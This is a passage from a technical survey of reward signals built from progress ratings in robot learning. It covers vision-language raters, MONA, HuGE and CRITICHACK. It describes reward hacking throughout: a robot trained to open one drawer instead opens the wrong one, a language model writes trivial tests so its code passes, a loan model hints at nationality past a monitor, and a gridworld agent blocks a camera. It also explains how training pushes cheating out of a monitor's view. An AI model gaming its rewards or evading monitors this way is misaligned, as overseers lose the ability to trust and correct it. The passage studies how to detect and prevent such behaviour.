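An engineer can also skip the training and ask a general vision-language model, which takes images and text, to rate the robot. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including two trained for the purpose, on 2,831 recordings with human-checked scores from 1 to 5. The larger of those two was off by 0.67 points on average. The best general model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, was off by 0.91, which is about 23 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These general models date from 2025 or earlier, so their averages are weak evidence of how accurate current ones are.

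Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had failed to open a drawer, and 2 to one that had opened it. It also gave 5 when a toy monkey was still hanging from the gripper above the towel it was supposed to be placed on. When the model was asked to describe the failed drawer attempt, its answer included a firm grasp and a pull, neither of which had happened.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot on these two tasks, with a single reward at the end of each attempt. They tested each policy 20 times.

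| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In this experiment the model's score was the whole reward. A false completion therefore changes the goal itself, and no later payment cancels it.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked a general model whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg, and trained a policy on the answers. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model often gave a positive answer too early, for example when the robot had only picked the object up.

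Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction instead of retraining the model. A second model takes the rater's mistakes on a few demonstrations and generates a new wording, which the system keeps if it scores better. The score weights rejecting unfinished attempts a hundred times more heavily than recognising finished ones. On a can-moving task, the share of unfinished clips the rater accepted fell from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of finished clips it recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%.

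That is a sensible trade for a learner. If the rater misses some successes, finishing still gets the highest reward, though less often, but if it accepts a half-finished attempt, the learner can stop there every time. Policies trained with the new wording did better in simulation, and on a real robot that put a lid on a pot, they did about as well as policies trained with a hand-written success test. But Gumbsch and colleagues measured the 0% on the same demonstrations they had used to choose the wording. Those were successful runs cut short, so they contain none of the odd failures a learner might discover.

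Models trained specifically to rate progress have a related weakness. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, made 500 simulated videos of a robot moving one of two objects on a table. They showed each video to the models twice, once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction to move the other object. The robot never went near that object, so its actual progress on the second instruction was zero throughout.

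| Model | Agreement with time order, correct instruction | Share of time the score rose, wrong instruction | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.98 | 76% | 46.8% |
| R²VLM | 0.92 | 82% | 41.5% |
| LRM | 0.83 | 11% | 38.6% |
| TOPReward (prompted general model) | 0.95 | 62% | 47.6% |
| ARS (prompted general model) | 0.995 | 8% | 57.9% |

Robometer's scores put the frames of a correct run in almost perfect order, but they also rose most of the time the robot was moving the wrong object. A tea-making arm rated this way could get credit for progress on stirring when it moves the sugar bowl.

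ARS uses two copies of a general model. One lists the events in a recording, and the other checks each event against the frames before it draws a progress curve. Hu and colleagues also had ARS correct Robometer's curves, which cut the share of time with false progress from 76% to under 9%.

The last column comes from a separate test on long LIBERO tasks, in which a policy imitated only the stretches of old recordings where the score rose. Imitating everything gave 44.2%, and selecting stretches with the simulator's record of progress gave 66.5%. LRM rarely gave false credit, but selecting with it did worse than imitating everything because its scores were so often flat that it discarded 86% of the material. These policies only copied recorded behaviour, so they could not search for actions that ARS overrates. ARS uses later frames to determine what happened earlier, so in its current form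 it can rate an attempt only after the attempt has ended.

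## Limiting what the learner can gain from the ratings

A learner trained on ratings will eventually come across some of the rater's mistakes, whether the rater is a person or a model. How much it can gain from them depends on how training uses the ratings. It can gain the most when the ratings are part of a reward that it adds up over time, and less when they are kept out of the reward entirely. Most ways of limiting this gain reduce performance somewhat.

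### Acting only on the next piece of feedback

One restriction is to stop the learner from planning for later feedback. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, did this with a greedy rule, in which ĥ(s, a) is the feedback that the program has learned to expect for action a in state s:

a = argmax ĥ(s, a)

By its third game of Tetris, the program cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs that had no trainer.

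The trainer has to supply all the foresight. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) states the assumption that people already consider the long-term solution when they give feedback. TAMER also has no methodical way of exploring.

Suppose the arm in the four-step tea task follows this rule and always moves to the state with the highest predicted rating. From the state rated 75, it can move forward to the one rated 100, so it finishes the task instead of waiting to collect more ratings. But from the first state, it still picks up the cold tea, because the rater gives that 90 and the first real step only 25. It also avoids necessary steps that lower the rating, such as emptying a cup of cold water.

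A greedy learner also has no incentive to manipulate its trainer over time. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers made a TAMER program behave worse whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. This got the program more feedback but hurt its performance. People tend to give a lot of feedback early in training and very little later, so a learner that planned ahead could gain by behaving worse in the same way.

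### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea into a safety method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state, the learner picks the action with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the task's immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the action with rewards from later steps, but MONA doesn't.

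MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps because no single step is enough. Suppose a robot can fool its rater by fetching a cloth and then hanging it over the camera. Fetching the cloth brings no reward by itself, and the overseer sees no use for it, so a MONA learner has no incentive to do it. If the robot can block the camera with one movement of its hand, MONA doesn't help.

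Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards, but under ordinary training the reward for the code also influenced how the model wrote tests. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

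In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher because it wrote more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged this.

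The third setting was a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The learner received 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but a learner that first blocked the camera could push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises the released data. After ordinary training, the learner hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also removed the hacking from a learner that initially always hacked.

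(A further environment, in which two agents bid in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never settled on it.)

### What MONA costs

MONA accounts for long-term consequences only as far as its overseer's forecasts do. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds a best policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the learner does at least as well as the expert. These results are encouraging for progress ratings, which behave roughly like values, because MONA uses each rating only to compare the actions available now and never adds the ratings up.

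The 99.9% result came from a nearly ideal case, in which the forecast was computed from a policy that already did the task as intended. When the forecast was noisy or missing, the learner had to look more than one step ahead to do the task reliably. It hacked less with no forecast than with a very noisy one.

A learner that looks further ahead can gain from more hacks. In a version of the grid where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the learner could safely look further ahead when more boxes were needed. An engineer usually doesn't know how many steps a hack would take, so the horizon has to be a cautious guess.

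A learner can also miss good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an expert overseer would probably have given it a low forecast. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

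The overseer must also judge an action by how promising it looks, not by how it turned out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the forecast with the result a separate, frozen model reached from the summary. The learner soon began hinting at nationality again because the hints influenced the frozen model's decision.

This matters for progress ratings because people usually give them after watching what happened. If a recording pauses ten times per attempt, each rating covers a tenth of the attempt, and the learner can combine all its actions in that stretch to raise the rating. MONA's protection then applies only between stretches. The protection is weaker still if the progress model uses later frames to judge earlier ones, as ARS does.

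Heath tested using a trained model to supply the forecast, as a progress model would. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances of intended and hacked behaviour, and the difference between the estimates served as the approval. In the best run, the learner never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

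### Using ratings only to guide exploration

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) presents Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method that uses people's judgements only to decide where a robot should explore and keeps them out of the reward. The engineer specifies the goal separately, as a target state or an image.

1. A person sees two states that the robot has already reached and picks the one closer to the goal.
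2. A model learns from these answers to estimate f, each state's distance from the goal.
3. The robot chooses a state it has visited before, with probability proportional to exp(−αf). It tries to return there and then acts at random.
4. The policy learns from the robot's own attempts. Whatever state an attempt reached, the actions leading up to it are an example of how to get there.

The last step, hindsight relabelling, doesn't use the human answers. If people wrongly prefer some state, the robot visits it often and learns how to reach it, but that state doesn't become the goal.

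The setting α controls how strongly the ratings influence where the robot explores. Suppose the tea-making arm has visited states rated 0, 25, 50 and 75, along with the cold tea rated 90, and that f is the fraction of the task remaining, so a rating of 75 gives f = 0.25. With α = 10, the arm starts 80% of its exploration from the cold tea and 18% from the state rated 75. Without the mistaken rating, the state rated 75 would get 92%, so the error makes useful exploration about five times rarer. With α = 50, the arm would start from the state rated 75 only about once in 1,800 attempts, and learning would nearly stop.

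Torne and colleagues compared HuGE with a method that turns the same kind of comparison into a reward, using simulated raters for both. They also trained a learner on a hand-written reward. The table gives the average distance left to the goal at the end of training, in each task's own units.

| Task | HuGE | Reward learned from comparisons | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
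| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE did better than the learned reward on every task. But on the last two tasks, the hand-written reward did just as badly as the learned one, even though it contained no rating errors. Much of HuGE's advantage on those tasks must therefore come from how it explores and learns, not from its protection against mistaken raters.

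Real people could also guide the robot. In the kitchen task, 109 volunteers in 13 countries guided a simulated arm that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. They gave 2,678 answers, mostly in sessions of about two minutes, and the arm learned faster than it had with simulated raters. A real robot that had first seen five demonstrations learned a pick-and-place task from about 130 answers by one person. This took 20 hours according to the main text and 30 according to the appendix. Learning to draw the letter U took 150 answers and about six hours.

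Torne and colleagues argue that bad feedback only slows exploration and the policy still converges to the optimal solution. Their noise tests support this, but they ran those tests only in the small four-room task with simulated raters. In a long task, a robot that keeps exploring the wrong places may not reach the goal in any practical amount of time.

The protection also depends on how the engineer specifies the goal. If the goal is a photograph of a full cup, which doesn't show whether the tea is fresh or cold, the arm may learn to reach the cold tea no matter what the raters answered. HuGE also doesn't teach the arm to be gentle, and random movements near a full cup could break things.

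### Paying only for new progress

If the ratings have to be part of the reward, an engineer can make sure that each level of progress earns credit only once. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, record the highest progress so far in an attempt and reward only increases in that maximum:

reward = max(p̂, p) − p̂

Here p̂ is the previous maximum and p is the new estimate, both from 0 to 1. In the tea task, an arm that steps back and forth between 50 and 75 now earns nothing after its first visit to 75. An arm isn't penalised when it has to empty a cup of cold water, but it isn't penalised for dropping the cup either, and it earns nothing for recovering until it passes its old maximum. As under the signed change, the arm still earns more for the cold tea than for fresh tea unless a separate completion reward makes up the difference.

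A single false progress estimate can also do lasting damage, as Yong and colleagues reported in April 2026. Their estimates came from a general vision-language model, which sometimes detected an object that wasn't there. They give the example of five consecutive estimates with a false peak in the middle.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress estimate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
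| Reward | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward after correction | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The false peak brings a reward of 0.8, and then real progress earns nothing until it passes 0.9. To prevent this, the software compares each estimate with the median of its neighbours, which is 0.15 for the third step, and discards any estimate that is too far above that median. The comparison needs later estimates, so the software calculates the rewards after the attempt.

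The median filter corrects only brief errors. If the arm picks up the cold tea and holds it, the neighbouring estimates are all 0.9 too, so the median is 0.9 and the error remains. Training could therefore favour mistakes that last over brief ones, which the filter removes.

### Withholding reward when the model is unsure

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) adds a test of confidence. Its model compares the robot's last few frames with every part of one successful demonstration, and the position of the best match gives the progress estimate. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the match is strong enough and the estimate exceeds the previous maximum. Otherwise it receives 0, and the maximum does not change.

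To see what the confidence test contributes, Yang and colleagues compared a failed attempt at folding a cloth with a successful one. With the test, RARM gave the failure half as much reward as the success. Without it, RARM gave the failure about 1.89 times as much, so removing the test turned a usable reward into a harmful one. Four other progress models, used with the same rule of giving 1 for each new maximum, gave the failure between 82% and 97% as much reward as the success. The comparison covers only one pair of recordings.

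RARM had the best overall results on nine simulated tasks. On real robots, Yang and colleagues compared it with a reward given only for success after 30 training attempts, and tested each policy 30 times.

| Task | Success reward only | With RARM |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 16 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Picking up an eraser | 9 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 5 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

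The difference on the drawer could easily be due to chance, but the one on the two-armed task is harder to dismiss.

A strict test also blocks real progress, and in simulation an overly strict threshold made learning worse, while a lenient test lets false matches through. Confidence here means that the scene resembles the demonstration, so a cup of cold tea that looks just like the finished cup could easily pass either test.

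A smaller problem is that the fixed reward of 1 can favor following the demonstration closely over finding a faster way. An arm that matches 20 successive parts of the demonstration earns 20, while one that takes a shortcut and matches only 10 earns 10. The shortcut is therefore worse for the arm unless discounting or the success reward makes up the difference.

### Ratings for the first value estimates

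Yong and colleagues use the progress reward only for the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps, to train the learner's initial value estimates. After that, the reward consists of task success and a bonus for "self-certainty", which measures how strongly the policy favours some actions over others.

A mistaken rating can then mislead the learner only for a while. Suppose the initial estimates give the cold tea a value of 0.9. Early in training, the arm tends to pick it up, but no success reward follows, so the estimate falls towards 0. The remaining risk is that the arm gets used to picking up the cold tea and stops trying anything else before the estimate has fallen.

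On simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the full method raised the success rate by up to 56 percentage points over the original policy. It outperformed the best earlier reinforcement-learning methods by up to 5 points on familiar kinds of task and up to 10 on new ones. The progress ratings mainly made the robot finish more efficiently, while most of the gain in success rate came from the self-certainty bonus. A policy can also exploit this bonus, increasing it by becoming more certain of a wrong action. Yong and colleagues give task success a larger weight to counter this.

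### Ratings for choosing what to copy

A progress model can also score old recordings, so that a policy copies the higher-scoring ones more closely. The policy never acts to earn the score, so it can't search for new behavior that the model scores too highly.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues did this in *Large Reward Models* (2026), with four real tasks on two kinds of robot. In every task, weighting the recordings by predicted progress worked better than ordinary imitation. Their model was not very accurate. On test images, its estimates differed from the elapsed-time labels by an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about half were within 0.2.

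Such errors do limited harm here. Suppose 50 of 100 recordings end with fresh tea, 10 with cold tea and 40 with a failure. The model scores them 100, 90 and 40, and the policy copies each in proportion to its score. Fresh tea's share of the training rises from 50% to 67%, and cold tea's only from 10% to 12%. By contrast, the same mistaken score of 90 made cold tea the best plan for an arm that maximised the signed change in rating.

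However, the policy can't learn anything the recordings don't contain. Poor scores can also discard useful material, as Hu and colleagues found. If an engineer repeatedly collects new recordings from the improved policy and weights those too, selection gradually turns back into optimisation against the model.

Wu and colleagues also used the predicted level of progress directly as a reward in simulation. It improved on imitation more than their other two learned rewards did, so the better result came from a use of the ratings that is more open to exploitation by the learner.

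The table lists the choices roughly from the most exposed to the least.

| How training uses the ratings | Failures it blocks | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for new maxima | Repeated credit for the same progress | False peaks, especially lasting ones; no penalty for setbacks |
| Reward for new maxima, with a confidence test | Also false progress when the match is weak | Confident mistakes; lost reward when the test is too strict |
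| Greedy choice of the next action (TAMER) | Waiting or looping to collect later ratings | Single actions that look good; getting stuck before a necessary setback |
| One-step training on an overseer's forecast (MONA) | Multi-step hacks, if the forecast ignores outcomes | Single-step hacks; misleading the overseer; missing plans the overseer can't foresee |
| Initial value estimates only | Lasting gains from mistaken ratings | Bad habits formed early in training |
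| Weighting of recorded behaviour | Searching for new ways to fool the rater | Copying overrated recordings; no new behaviour |
| Choice of where to explore (HuGE) | Any reward for high ratings | Slow or unsafe exploration; mistakes in the separate goal |

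## Testing a progress signal before and during training

Engineers usually check in two ways whether human ratings or a trained progress model provide a signal good enough to train on. Before training, they check that the signal scores successful attempts higher than failed ones. During training, they check that the robot's success rate rises. Tracking the success rate would have revealed the failure of the policy that Gumbsch and colleagues trained on a general model's answers, because its reward rose while it never fitted the nut onto the peg.

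Some failures pass both checks. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The robot became more likely to open the middle drawer, but also more likely to open the wrong one.

### The wrong drawer

In the simulated cabinet, the drawer above the middle one started partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. Luo and colleagues counted a failed attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer had moved more than 20 mm further out. They took these labels from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward model never received.

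The robot started with a policy that imitated demonstrations, then trained for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Robometer, the progress model that also estimates the chance of success, processed eight images from each attempt, and its estimate at the last image was the robot's only reward. For comparison, other runs used the same training but based the reward on how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

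Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points, over 512 test attempts per policy.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's chance of success | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's progress and success estimates combined | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
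| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both numbers rose in all five Robometer runs. When the reward was true completion, only success clearly rose. The other number changed by 1.6 points, which could be chance. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the difference (p = 0.008) must come from the reward.

The combined reward is the only one of these that counts estimated progress throughout the attempt. It follows *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which subtracts 1 at each step, adds back the estimated progress (from 0 to 1), and stops the attempt once the estimated chance of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, that stopping test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes. It also accepted the wrong drawer sooner, at step 236 of 300 on average, versus 295 for successes. Stopping early avoids the remaining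 per-step penalties, so opening the wrong drawer often earned a higher total reward than opening the right one.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that RoboReward gave its top score to a robot that picked up the wrong object. Robometer did better in their trials, but it had the same fault with the drawers.

The behaviour carried over to a physical robot when Luo and colleagues ran the starting and trained policies on a real arm and cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of trials at the start, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on true completion. The gap between the two rewards was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, though the Robometer rise could be due to chance.

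### How an accurate signal hid the fault

A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer reached 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot achieved very little. The figure was 0.914 against those failures and 0.539 against wrong-drawer failures.

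The overall figure is an average of those two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, or 17%:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

A signal can therefore barely detect one kind of failure and still look accurate, as long as that kind is rare before training. On another drawer layout, the overall figure was 0.813 even though Robometer tended to score the wrong drawer higher than the right one.

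Luo and colleagues also rescored the same images with different instructions. When the instruction was to look for an open top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one (0.75 on average, against 0.60). With the instruction "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt averaged below 0.02. So the model's scores depend on the type of task but mostly not on which drawer the instruction names.

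### Which outcomes training multiplies

The accuracy figure explains why the check before training passed. To see why success rose anyway, it helps to know what training does to each outcome. Many methods penalise the learner for departing from its initial policy, so that it maximises

average score − β × KL(new policy, initial policy)

KL divergence measures how differently the two policies behave and is 0 if they behave identically. The penalty strength is β.

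Let p₀ be the probability of some attempt under the initial policy, p its probability after training and r its score. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one attempt to another can't bring any gain. That requires r − β log(p/p₀) to be the same for every attempt, which rearranges to

p = p₀ × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each attempt's frequency by the exponential of its score over β, then rescales.

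This invented example resembles the drawer task and uses β = 0.5. For simplicity, every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score / 0.5) | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 33% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.69 | 27% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 40% |

The shares of successes and wrong-drawer failures both nearly double, at the expense of attempts that achieved little. Wrong-drawer failures grow if the signal scores them well above the average attempt (0.39 here), even if it doesn't score them above successes. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, the shares become 49% success and 41% wrong drawer. The ratio between them stays at 17 to 14 however weak the penalty gets.

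A small preference for the wrong drawer lowers the success rate, but only late in training. If the wrong drawer scores 0.9 instead of 0.8, success still rises to 31% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.05 it falls to 14%, below where it started, and the robot opens the wrong drawer 86% of the time. An engineer watching the success rate would see only improvement before that late decline.

Luo and colleagues saw this later stage in a smaller experiment, where the learner could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise for its movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In another, these failures rose from 14 to 53, while successes fell from 10 to 4.

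When the whole robot policy can change, the rule is an approximation, because training can also produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed. It was still fairly accurate when Luo and colleagues applied it to the initial policy's recorded attempts, with β set so that the average score rose by as much as it had in training. The rule gave +9.7 points for success and +7.2 for wrong-drawer failures, compared with +10.0 and +10.2 from training over eight runs.

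The individual attempts fit the same explanation. On the other drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from identical starting conditions before and after training. Over five runs, 189 attempts changed from other kinds of failure to wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 changed from successes to wrong-drawer failures. Another 302 changed from other kinds of failure to successes.

### A check on the initial policy's own failures

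The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so an engineer can apply it before training:

1. Run the initial policy on a fixed set of test conditions.
2. Sort the attempts by what actually happened, using a simulator's record or a person who watches the videos, and not the signal under test.
3. Score every attempt with the signal.
4. For each kind of failure, compare its average score with the average of the attempts it competes with. If the failure scores higher, expect training to make it more common.

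Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts per study for this check, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The check would also work for human ratings. If raters gave the tea-making arm's attempts an average of 40, but gave 90 to those that ended with the cold cup, the check would flag the cold tea even if the ratings separated fresh tea from dropped cups well.

The hard part is deciding what to compare a failure with. In the drawer task, any attempt could turn into a wrong-drawer failure, so the right comparison is the average over all attempts. In Luo and colleagues' other task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, the decoy, stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position rather than its colour, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target, and the two had to be compared with each other.

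Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions, almost regardless of which cube the robot used. With a near-red decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the check predicted problems in training. When the cubes were swapped, correct stacks scored higher. Luo and colleagues finalized their predictions before training three policies for each arrangement.

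| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted rise in wrong stacks? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the flagged arrangement, training on true success eliminated the wrong stacks, which showed that the task was learnable. In the two arrangements without a flag, training with Robometer as the reward raised success to 88% and 84%.

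The check was right in all nine cases, counting the drawer studies and the tests of a repair, and in seven of them the prediction came before training. That is a strong record for a test that takes so few resources, although all nine cases come from one research team and two tasks.

### Removing the false credit

If the check flags a signal, training on it less doesn't solve the problem. On the second drawer layout, wrong-drawer failures were up by 0.7 points a quarter of the way through training, 2.0 at the halfway mark, 2.7 at three quarters and 3.8 at the end. Stopping early would have meant fewer of these failures but also a smaller gain in success.

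Luo and colleagues instead changed the images. After each attempt, their software used the simulator's record to return every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place, then redrew the eight images for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed it next to an unchanged cabinet. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only slightly.

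The check no longer flagged a problem, and the training results were consistent with that. On the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks fell from 20% to 0% and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with true completion. The physical robot opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on ordinary images.

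Simpler repairs failed. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, and neither did scoring each attempt under both instructions and subtracting the score for the wrong drawer. Giving no reward whenever another object had moved by more than 1 mm reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer that far.

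Redrawing the images needs a simulator and an instruction that makes clear which objects should move. It can also hide damage, a drawback these experiments didn't measure. If the tea-making arm knocks over the sugar bowl on its way to the kettle, the new images show the bowl upright again, so something other than the progress signal would have to penalize the damage.

### Where the check can miss

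The check can't flag behaviour that the initial policy never produces. Under the exponential rule, a behaviour with a starting frequency of 0 stays at 0, but exploration during real training can produce it. Repeating the check on new attempts during training would be sensible, though it means labelling outcomes again each time.

It also covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to count. Luo and colleagues knew to check whether the wrong drawer had been opened, but a person who sorts the same videos only into "opened" and "not opened" is repeating the ordinary success check.

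Average scores can mislead when the penalty is weak. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the same comparison of averages for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs, and shows that a few answers with very high scores can reverse the predicted result. (Its β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.) In the drawer example, suppose nine in ten wrong-drawer attempts score 0.2 and the tenth scores 1. Their average is 0.28, below the overall average of 0.31, so the check doesn't flag them. Yet at β = 0.1 the rule raises wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 38%, nearly all of them copies of the rare attempt that scored 1. An engineer should therefore look at the highest-scoring attempts individually as well as at the averages.

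Choosing the comparison group also takes judgement. For the stacking arrangement with two decoy colours, applying the rule to each colour separately gave the wrong answer for near-red. Luo and colleagues predicted correctly because they had reasoned beforehand that the policy chose one position for both colours.

The main experiments used an estimated chance of success as the reward, given once at the end of an attempt. The runs with RoboReward's score, a progress estimate from 1 to 5, and those with the combined reward did use estimated progress, but no run used ratings from people. The check also matters less when the ratings serve only as a potential alongside an independent completion reward, because a high rating for the wrong drawer then brings no lasting gain.

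### Progress as an alarm for reward hacking

Progress ratings could also help people monitor a learner that trains on some other reward. Yu and colleagues proposed this with the example of a cleaning robot that gets +1 every time it cleans a room. The robot ejects dirt, cleans it up, and collects the reward again instead of moving on to the next room.

Suppose the house has five rooms and a robot earns one point each time it cleans a room. A robot that cleans every room once earns 5 points and brings the house to 100% clean. A robot that cleans the same room twenty times earns 20 points, but a person rating the state of the house never rates it above 20%. The rating reveals the problem because it depends on how much of the house is clean, so a rater who gave extra credit for effort would miss it.

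Yu and colleagues did not train a robot to test the idea. Their recordings give it some support, since ratings stopped climbing when the tea-making arm kept "stirring" without a stirrer. The recordings also show how it could raise false alarms, since the person in the lobby who returned the arm to its starting position and began again got lower ratings for a while before succeeding.

An automatic version already works reasonably well for ordinary failures. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues gave Robometer 100 recordings of a real robot, 70 of them failures, and looked for progress estimates that dropped, stalled or swung up and down. Robometer's average F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.81 over seven tasks. RoboReward scored 0.74 and GPT-5 mini, a general model, scored 0.33. However, Luo and colleagues' robot learned to open the wrong drawer when it was trained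 on scores from the same system, Robometer.

The difference is whether training selects for the signal's mistakes. The cleaning robot is rewarded for cleaning, so nothing in its training favours tricks that happen to get high progress ratings. Training does favour those tricks once the ratings become the reward.

The exponential rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that when a robot cheats, it does so in view of the camera 90% of the time, earning a rating of 20, and out of view 10% of the time, earning a rating of 90. If the ratings stay out of training, they expose 90% of the cheating. If training instead uses the ratings as the reward, scaled from 0 to 1, with β = 0.1, the rule multiplies the relative weight of hidden cheating by about 8,100 and that of visible cheating by about 7. The ratings then expose less than 1% of the cheating, even though the rater is as careful as before,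 because the robot now does almost all of it out of view.

*hacktrace* (2026), which studies monitors for language models that write code, describes the same feedback loop, in which optimising against a monitor changes the behaviour it has to detect. Training against a monitor doesn't always make it fail. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) included two kinds of monitor in a model's reward, and hacking stayed low in all three runs with each kind. After training, the monitors still flagged nearly all of a set of 278 hacking responses, with few false alarms. But the researchers had supplied those responses and used the same set before and after training, so the result shows that the monitors still recognised familiar hacks, not that they would catch new ones the trained model might invent.

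It is safest to keep at least one measure that is never used in the reward. For the tea-making arm, that could be a second group of raters with a different camera angle, or someone who tastes the tea. But an engineer who keeps restarting training until the held-back ratings look good is also selecting for high held-back ratings, though more slowly than training on them would.

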